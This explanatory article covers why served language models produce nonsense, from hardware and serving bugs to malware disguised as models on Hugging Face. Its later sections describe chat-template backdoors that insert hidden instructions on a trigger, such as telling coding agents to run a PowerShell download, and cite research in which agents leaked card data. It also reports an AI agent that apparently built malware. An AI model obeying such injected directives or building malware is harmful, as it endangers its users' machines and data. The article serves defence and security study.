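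Faulty chips are hard to identify. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, where standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of defective devices. The errors depended on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. For example, one GPU made mistakes in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but none in the 16-bit matrix units that perform most of a language model's calculations. When the researchers replayed the calculations that had raised an alarm, some devices failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds showed no warning signs.

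Meta (2025) found that its Hardware Sentinel system, which looks for anomalies without setting machines aside for testing, outperformed test-based methods by 41%.

Faults can also develop with age. Only a quarter of the faults Zheng and colleagues studied appeared during testing before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The faults were intermittent, which misled the company's engineers. In one case they restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in several of the runs, and the rest went normally. Engineers facing such a failure tend to suspect the software first, and can spend days or weeks investigating it.

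Silent corruption is nonetheless an unlikely explanation for a small operator's random tokens. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detection system during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server running continuously would have one incident about every 28 years. The real rate could be higher, since the system can't catch everything and an operator may use older or worse-cooled hardware, but a bad download or a software bug is still a much more likely cause.

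Errors caused by a faulty chip tend to recur on the same device. Lei and colleagues found this in every incident they detected, although a faulty GPU might repeat a calculation correctly many times before failing again. One of their GPUs occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity for a matrix multiplication that should have given $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$. The model's files remain intact and should work normally on another machine.

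### Intact weights, faulty serving

An undamaged model on working hardware can still return nonsense if the surrounding software is wrong. With a tokenizer from another model, the prompt is converted to the ids of unrelated tokens, and the reply is decoded into the wrong text. The output can look much like that of a model with random weights.

A wrong chat template usually does less damage. The network still receives the user's words, but the markers between speakers are missing or unfamiliar. The model may then ignore an instruction, continue the user's message instead of answering it, or fail to stop.

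Faulty numerical kernels can also make a model return nonsense. Kernels are small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip, and developers often rewrite them to make models faster. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving people nonsensical answers. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and the kernels gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of opening its investigation and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours later.

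Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took much longer to untangle a set of faults in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, to which the company's status page *Model output quality* (2025) linked on 17 September, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September:

| Fault | Period in 2025 | Models | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
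| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| Faulty token selection | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back from 4 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given |

The routing bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts, of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users kept getting bad responses while others noticed nothing. The bug was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on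 Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The fix reached Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and was still rolling out on Bedrock when the postmortem was published.

The output corruption came closest to random tokens. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected the two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

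The token-selection bug had a longer history. Claude's token probabilities were in a 16-bit format, but the compiler that prepared the code for TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits. Two steps could therefore disagree about which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

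Losing the top token can change a reply drastically. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, removing the first would raise the second to 88%. The server would then choose a token to which the model had given a probability of less than 5%, even though all the network's calculations were correct.

Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the bug. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were running. The company reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

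Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. An operator with one server and one model has a simpler task, but a handful of test prompts may still miss a fault that affects 1% of requests.

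Open-source serving software has similar bugs. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving engine, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The symptoms ranged from gibberish and repetitive loops to small drops in test scores. Lower scores were the most common, at 43.8% of reported issues. The causes were spread across the software:

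| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving engine's own logic | 30.6% |
| The engine's version of the model, including wrong settings and chat templates | 25.5% |
| Numerical kernels | 24.5% |
| Rounding errors, with no mistake in the code | 19.4% |

The researchers found these reports by searching for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", so the shares cover only bugs that people notice and report. In one case, vLLM mishandled an attention setting in Google's Gemma 3. Accuracy on one test fell by nearly 30% with no error message, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. Asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 in Transformers and $100 in vLLM, and its working was equally fluent in both.

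Transformers gave the right answer with the same weights, which placed the fault in vLLM. Ekka, the researchers' diagnostic system, automates this kind of comparison. It runs a model in both programs and measures how far each component's output differs from the reference:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert_2}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

$X_T$ is the output of a component in the suspect software, $X_R$ is the output of the matching component in the reference software at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference output at full precision. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the suspect software's error is about as large as ordinary rounding would produce. The first component after which the ratio stays high is the likely source of the bug.

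On a set of known errors, the system's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30 on average. The system also found four errors in vLLM and SGLang that the developers hadn't known about, and they confirmed all four. The method assumes that the reference software is correct, and it can't help if the weights are bad, because both programs would then return nonsense.

### Models that are random on purpose

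Some published models have never been trained. After every change to the code, developers of libraries such as Transformers need to check that each type of model still loads, runs and saves correctly. Downloading gigabytes of weights for every check would be slow and expensive, so they use miniature models whose weights are random numbers. These have the same kinds of layers as the real models, but far fewer and smaller ones. The text they produce doesn't need to make sense, because the tests check things like the shape of the output, or whether a saved model gives the same output after reloading.

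These models often have "tiny-random" in their names. In *Update weights (#4)*, Rocketknight1, a Hugging Face employee, replaced the weights of one of them to correct its tensor names. The new file is 453,864 bytes, so it can hold at most about 113,000 32-bit weights, compared with hundreds of millions in even a small working language model.

An operator who loads a test model by mistake gets nearly uniform noise, as with any untrained network. The loader gives no warning because every tensor is present and has the right name and shape. The operator can usually identify the mistake from the file's size and the repository's name or description.

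Attackers can also disguise a malicious model as a test model. They can generate a valid file of random weights in seconds and name it something like "tiny-random", so that the output seems innocent to anyone who sees it. A genuine test model for a standard architecture doesn't need custom model code, so an operator who finds Python files next to its weights should check what they are for.

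## How do attackers disguise malware as a model?

A decoy model needs only a way to run code on the victim's machine and a reason for someone to load it, so attackers can leave out the trained network. One decoy from March 2026 consisted of little more than a configuration file for a Qwen2 model and 10 kilobytes of malware.

### How the code gets to run

The most direct method is to hide the malware in custom model code. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which Python file in the repository defines the model. If `trust_remote_code` is on, Transformers runs that file before reading any weights.

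Attackers can hide the payload in a pickle file that looks like the model's weights. The victim doesn't have to enable any setting, but PyTorch's restricted reader should refuse the file, so attackers depend on old installations and on people who turn the restriction off. The security company Rapid7 describes attackers using Hugging Face to distribute `.pth` files, a common form of PyTorch checkpoint, that install remote access trojans. These programs let an attacker control a computer remotely.

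Some attackers bypass the loader by including instructions in the repository for the user to run a malicious script. No setting in Transformers or PyTorch can prevent this, because neither library runs the script.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards, a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository used OpenAI's description and contained malware for Windows.

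HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The attacker changed the instructions, telling users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

As a decoy, the `loader.py` script first defined a class named `DummyModel`, generated an artificial dataset and printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested a file-integrity check, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the repository, so comparing the repository's files with their published hashes would not have revealed the attack.

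The command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing data. The program took screenshots and collected browser passwords and session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and server login keys. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS the command failed, and the script hid the error.

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that combined either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and a noun with four. High counts make a repository look trustworthy, and more real users see it when it is on the trending list. Nobody knows how many of the downloads came from people, or how many of those people ran the script.

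Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account named `anthfu`, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, each containing a nearly identical `loader.py` that fetched its command from the same address. The repository names borrowed from popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five included "GGUF". Even a GGUF file does not protect against a separate script in the same repository.

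### Borrowed names

A copied name works best when users have little to compare it with. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles, 2024) describes a fake version of DeepSeek-R2, a model that many people were waiting for. (The printed date, July 2024, is probably wrong, because the article describes DeepSeek-R1 as already popular, and that model came out in January 2025.) The payload was a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The fake used PyTorch's format, whereas DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors.

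An attacker can also take over a name that once belonged to a genuine publisher. On Hugging Face, a repository's address consists of its owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, other people's programs may keep requesting models from the old address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker could register the abandoned name, recreate the old address and upload a malicious model there. Programs that request the model by name would then receive the attacker's files. A similar risk arises when an owner transfers a model to another account.

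Unit 42 calls this technique model namespace reuse. Cloud companies' model catalogues can also point to abandoned names, so Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it says the underlying weakness remains. The attack can work even if the victim checked the model carefully a year earlier and has changed nothing since. Pinning a revision should help, because the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain it.

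Attackers also disguise malware as miniature test models, which people expect to have tiny files and give meaningless answers. An attacker used this disguise in the largest campaign of autumn 2026.

### The qwen2-tiny campaign

The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories that an attacker had published through seven Hugging Face accounts from September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who ran models on graphics processors with Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for managing and serving models. Such machines are valuable for mining cryptocurrency.

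The attack relied on victims allowing custom model code to run, and did not require a software flaw. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptominer, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed other attackers' miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands there.

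Pluto's researchers uncovered the first wave of the campaign through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. After they complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, removed the linked accounts. Within days the attacker published 19 more repositories in a second wave. A later version included a script that could escape from a container, an isolated environment in which operators often run a model, and take over the host server.

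By 28 October, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not identified the threat. Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but missed what the Python code would do.

The number of victims is unknown. Pluto's researchers warn that download counts don't measure infections, because one machine can fetch a model many times and a download alone doesn't run the code. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, or roughly 18 cents for each download of the main repository. That would fit a small number of infected machines or mining that administrators soon stopped. In one episode, nine machines, probably in a single cluster, began mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes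 later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker motivated by money. The evidence is code comments in simplified Chinese, control servers in Alibaba's cloud, and the attacker's active hours. None of it identifies a person, and an attacker could fake the first two.

### Other decoys without weights

The 10-kilobyte decoy used a pickle file instead of custom code. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) reports finding it on 30 March, three days after someone uploaded it as `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, when it already had 108 downloads. The supposed weight file, `pytorch_model.bin`, was 10,240 bytes long and opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Hugging Face's scanners apparently couldn't read its outdated PyTorch archive format. Every scan result was either "No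 issue" or "Queued", although the malicious command was in plain text.

The configuration described a Qwen2 network with 24 layers and hidden vectors of 896 numbers. These are the dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B, which has more than 400 million weights and takes up over 800 megabytes at two bytes each, more than 80,000 times the size of the file. halaali198 estimates that such a model needs about 300 megabytes, or 30,000 times the size of the file, which looks too low.

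The repository's history shows seven uploads on 27 March and five more in an 11-minute span the next day. halaali198 suspects that the attacker was adjusting the payload. The report describes the victim loading the model with an ordinary Transformers command, but doesn't discuss PyTorch's restricted reader, which should refuse the file.

An AI agent probably built another set of decoys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a supposed variant of Meta's Llama whose files held a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets, including an API key and a database password, to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded from the leaked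 data, with high confidence, that the creator was an agent called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog hasn't identified the person directing it.

This model could run malicious code in several ways. The configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files carried the same payload, and the chat template was written to escape the sandbox in which Transformers runs templates. PyTorch's restricted reader blocks the pickle files. Transformers blocks the template, but a server that processes templates with an ordinary Jinja interpreter would not block it.

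The stolen data went to the attacker's Hugging Face repository through the site's normal upload service. An operator watching network traffic would have seen only a connection to Hugging Face, which is hard to distinguish from a model download.

After the first model, the agent uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, the account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights and for which Hugging Face showed no warning. The repository's code searched for the settings and storage folders of what looks like a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the agent had obtained a real victim's data.

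### A payload that runs before the error

A payload can run before a model fails to load. The clearest evidence is two malicious PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in early 2025. Both had a reverse shell at the start of their pickle data, which became invalid shortly after that code. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one at a time, without first checking that the whole file is valid. If malicious instructions come before a broken part of the file, they run before Python reaches that part and reports an error.

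ReversingLabs confirmed this order with a harmless test. The researchers made a valid pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, then damaged a copy near its end. When they loaded the damaged copy, Python reported an error, but the text file was already on the disk. Hugging Face's scanner at the time, Picklescan, also stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous instructions.

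The two models had another defect. PyTorch expects a ZIP archive, but the attacker used 7z, a different compression format. ReversingLabs says this prevented PyTorch's ordinary loading function from opening the files. A victim who loaded them in the usual way would have seen an error, and the payload would not have run. The reverse shell could start only after the victim or another program had unpacked the archive and read the pickle data inside.

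So a load error can occur before or after the payload runs, and the victim may not be able to tell which. The 7z format probably made these two models ineffective against ordinary users, and ReversingLabs thinks they look more like a test of a new method than a campaign. Neither model had a copied description or imitated a popular model. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

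### Running code with `trust_remote_code` off

In the attacks on Transformers users described so far, the victim had to allow custom code or load an unsafe file. For about six months, some versions of Transformers had a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that removed this requirement. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains how one extra field in `config.json` could make the library download and run a stranger's code even with `trust_remote_code` off.

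Three parts of the library combined to cause it:

1. Transformers copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings. These included fields whose names begin with an underscore, which Python programmers use for internal values that outsiders shouldn't set.

2. One internal setting, `_attn_implementation_internal`, chose the code for the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to others in the text. Transformers could obtain faster kernels for this step from Hugging Face. If the setting looked like a repository name, the library treated it as the address of a kernel.

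3. Transformers downloaded the kernel's Python package and imported it, which ran the code inside. This route never checked `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers replaced the public version of the attention setting with the user's own choice when it read a configuration, and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it did not remove the internal version when reading a configuration, which was the only point where an attacker could supply it.

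In Pluto's demonstration, the model loaded normally and without a warning. The malicious package included empty stand-ins for the functions the library expected, so loading could finish without an error. A person following the usual advice would have had no decision to make and no script to inspect. Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, told SiliconANGLE that organisations had spent years building policies on the idea that the setting made loading safe (*Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026).

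According to Pluto, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. The vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is more convincing because its researchers traced the flaw to a change introduced in 4.56.0.

Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions between 29 August 2025 and 4 March 2026, but this figure greatly overstates the exposure, since the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither figure is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto argues that the exposed machines were unusually valuable, because organisations with graphics processors and cloud credentials were the most likely to have installed `kernels`. Pluto names no real attack that used the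 flaw.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers 5.3.0, ten days after Pluto first reported it. The library now ignores two dangerous internal fields in a downloaded configuration and requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would prefer a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, because developers can't foresee every dangerous field. The separate LightGlue flaw supports this concern, since it also let a configuration value switch on custom code and remained until version 5.5.0.

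Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in only one item among routine kernel fixes, and the official record didn't appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

A year earlier, in April 2025, researchers disclosed a similar flaw in PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code even with `weights_only=True`. Both settings block the usual attacks, but neither guarantees that an unknown model is safe to load.

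### What did the victims see?

Most reports on decoys describe the malicious code in detail but barely mention what the victim sees on screen, so the last column below is partly inferred from how the files and loaders work.

| Case | What the report describes | What a user probably saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Fake training output | The same, and on Windows perhaps a request for administrator rights |
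| `qwen2-tiny` | Nothing about the screen | An error about missing weights, unless the custom code prevented it |
| `lqc_model` | Nothing about the screen | A load that stalled, then an error or a model with random weights |
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` and `mistral-7b-utterance` | No known victim | An error about unusable or missing weights |
| nullifAI | An error after the payload, in a test file | An error before the payload, unless something unpacked the archive first |
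| Fake DeepSeek-R2 | Nothing about the screen | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-4372 demonstration | Normal loading | No real victim known |

**None of these reports describes a decoy that returned random tokens.** The published cases involve fake progress, missing weights and load errors. This is only moderate evidence that decoys returning random tokens are rare, because researchers usually find decoys by inspecting their code or watching what happens as they load, and have little reason to prompt a model after seeing it run shell commands. For example, halaali198's *Malicious ML Model Report* describes finding a second decoy, `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, in May 2026 by monitoring the loading step.

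The `lqc_model` file shows how a decoy could produce noise without any effort by the attacker. Its payload used a Python function that waits for a command to finish, so if the attacker's server accepted the connection, loading would have paused until the attacker disconnected. If the file then gave the loader an empty set of tensors, Transformers could have issued its usual warning about newly initialised weights, filled the network with random numbers and continued, leaving the user with a model that ran but returned nonsense. If the file gave the loader anything else, loading would probably have stopped with an error.

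Custom model code could have the same result by building a network from the configuration and leaving the random starting values in place. The repository then needs no weight file.

Outputting nonsense would have some advantages for an attacker over returning an error. An operator who gets an error is likely to delete the model at once, while one who gets nonsense may spend hours changing the temperature, chat template and software version. The `qwen2-tiny` miner didn't need that extra time, because it ran as a separate process that could continue after the model had failed. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion altogether can add the payload to a copy of a working model's weights.

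## Can a model carry malware and still answer normally?

A model can answer normally and still carry malware, because its answers depend on only part of what an operator downloads. An attacker can append a program to the end of the model file or add hidden instructions to the chat template without changing the weights. Attackers did both on Hugging Face in November 2026. Researchers have also hidden malware inside the weights with little effect on the model's accuracy.

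### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files. Their weights totalled 2.56 petabytes, too much to download, so Düzgün fetched only the header and the end of each file, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). Düzgün also analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review excluded security tests and research samples, leaving five malicious models, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

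The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, although the title of Düzgün's report calls these downloads "victims". Loading one of the files does not start the malware. The download count rose quickly, from 1,502 on the day of the scan to the 2,807 that Faisal (2026) reported for 28 November in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

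Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

### A program after the last tensor

The Mir2k account uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Both were "uncensored" versions of existing models, altered to refuse fewer requests. The attacker had added a Windows remote access trojan called ollie after the last tensor in each file.

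The trojan does not affect the model's answers, because GGUF runtimes read only the tensors listed in the header. If the data section starts at byte $d$, and tensor $i$ starts $o_i$ bytes into that section and is $s_i$ bytes long, the model ends at

$$d + \max_i\,(o_i + s_i)$$

The runtime doesn't need to read past the end of the model's data. llama.cpp's size check catches only files that are too short, so extra bytes after that point cause no error or warning. Mir2k's trojan took up 11.47 megabytes of this extra space.

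The safetensors loader would reject such a file because the tensors must fill the file exactly, but an attacker can still poison the chat template that comes with the model.

GGUF files have other places to hide data. Local Model Watch lists several that Düzgün demonstrated in the lab. An attacker can enlarge the padding between the header and the weights to several megabytes, or join a ZIP archive to the model so that Python can read the same file as a program. Data can also sit inside quantised weights. Some GGUF formats store a block of weights as small integers with a shared scale. If the scale is zero, every weight in the block is zero whatever the integers are, so the integers can hold any data.

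### A template changed days later

Mir2k relied on the chat template and the user to start the trojan. The templates were clean when the attacker uploaded the models. On 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a particular command for PowerShell, the command-line tool built into Windows. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

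The attacker changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. The first version of the command looked for the model in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Once running, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

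Until 26 November, the models' output showed no sign of the attack. After that, each answer began with an odd command but was otherwise normal, and some users might have taken the command for a quirk of the model. An operator who inspected the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who downloaded a model before the template changed has the trojan on disk without the instruction that triggers it. Pinning the earlier revision would have kept the template clean but would not have removed the trojan.

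The account also held 12 empty repositories named after models people expected, such as `Qwen4-27B`, so the attacker may have planned to repeat the method.

### Instructions meant for coding agents

The timdedid models contained no hidden program. They were three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model, advertised to people who work in security. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system directive to the text the model received. The directive told the model to use a PowerShell tool to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

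The attack targeted people who used the model to run a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and execute commands. It worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. In an ordinary chat window the model can't execute commands, so the instruction should do little harm. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

"What is" is so common in questions that even a short test would probably set off the trap. But a tester who asked "What is the capital of France?" in a chat window might still get the right answer and conclude that the model was safe.

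### How well do poisoned templates work?

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, had measured this kind of attack before anyone reported it in real use. They write the poisoned template $T'$ as a small change to the original template $T$:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

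Here $m$ is the conversation, $\tau$ is a trigger phrase and $\pi$ is the attacker's hidden instruction, placed before everything else the model reads. The change takes fewer than ten lines in templates that may be hundreds of lines long.

When a prompt lacks the trigger, the altered template gives the model the same text as the original would. The weights are also the same, so every token has the same probability. Test prompts can't expose the attack unless one of them contains the trigger.

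The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they asked 500 factual questions and used "please answer precisely" to trigger a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. They also tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

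| Measure | No attack | Poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers, average of 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent carried out the attacker's task: GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Agent carried out the attacker's task: Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
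| Agent carried out the attacker's task: Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

The wrong answers were fluent, so a reader who didn't know the facts would have no reason to suspect an attack. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood, but with the trigger it answered medicine.

The abstract reports a success rate above 80% for links, but this holds only for the visible and hidden links, not the encoded ones. It also reports that the results hold across four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), but that comparison covered only three of the 18 models. Their success rates in the other engines differed from those in llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. The result is plausible for other models too, because each engine runs the template before it runs the network.

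In most failures, Qwen3-8B either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its low score does not mean that it recognised the attack. The models were much smaller than any the researchers tested as agents, so these rates are a poor guide to how often that attack would have succeeded.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop poisoned templates. These defences filter or mark outside content, such as web pages and emails, where a prompt injection attacker places instructions. A poisoned template instead puts its instruction in the part of the prompt that the model gives the highest priority. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

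Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on a complete web-browsing agent running Qwen3-14B. They asked it to buy two items from a mock shop, with the template set to trigger when a form for card details appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials with tasks that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can finish its task correctly while stealing its user's data.

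*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a related attack that uses the template stored with the tokenizer to insert the attacker's instruction after the system prompt. The attack also requires no training.

### Malware inside the weights

An attacker can also hide data in the weights themselves, and deleting trailing bytes or replacing a template won't remove it. The technique comes from hiding messages in photographs, where changing the lowest bit of each pixel is invisible to the eye. Changing a weight's lowest bits has about as little effect on the model. Qwen2-0.5B has more than 400 million weights, so one bit from each could hold at least 50 megabytes, over four times the size of Mir2k's trojan.

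In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) went further by replacing 24 of the 32 bits in each chosen weight with malware, although Düzgün describes their method as writing malware into the low bits. The remaining eight bits, which set the sign and most of the exponent, kept the number within a normal range. The original value was otherwise lost, so the method relied on the network having more neurons than it needed.

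The researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. The model was 93.75% accurate, and its file was 178 megabytes. They could hide 26.8 megabytes of malware in one layer and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Freezing that layer and retraining the rest of the network for one pass through the data raised the amount to 36.9 megabytes, about a fifth of the file. When they replaced every neuron in the layer, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

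They also hid malware in ready-made models that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, this time without retraining:

| Model | File size | Accuracy before | With 3.4 MB hidden | With 7.1 MB hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 548 MB | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ResNet18 | 45 MB | 69.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| MobileNet | 14 MB | 71.9% | 39.7% | 0.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so MobileNet had lost everything it had learned. An attacker who hides too much data in a small model can therefore accidentally make it output nonsense.

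These results don't carry over directly to language models. Language models have many more weights in which to hide data, but developers usually store each weight in 16 bits or fewer, which leaves fewer bits to spare. Replacing whole weights also risks destroying a super weight, the kind whose loss ruined Llama-7B. Changing only the lowest bits of each weight should be safer for the attacker. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) changed the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers, without first looking for unimportant ones, and could hide significant amounts of data in every model it covered.

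Hidden malware can't run on its own, because the loader and the network use it only as numbers. Wang and colleagues assume that a separate program is already running on the victim's machine. That program reads the chosen layer, reassembles the hidden bytes, checks the result against a stored hash and runs it.

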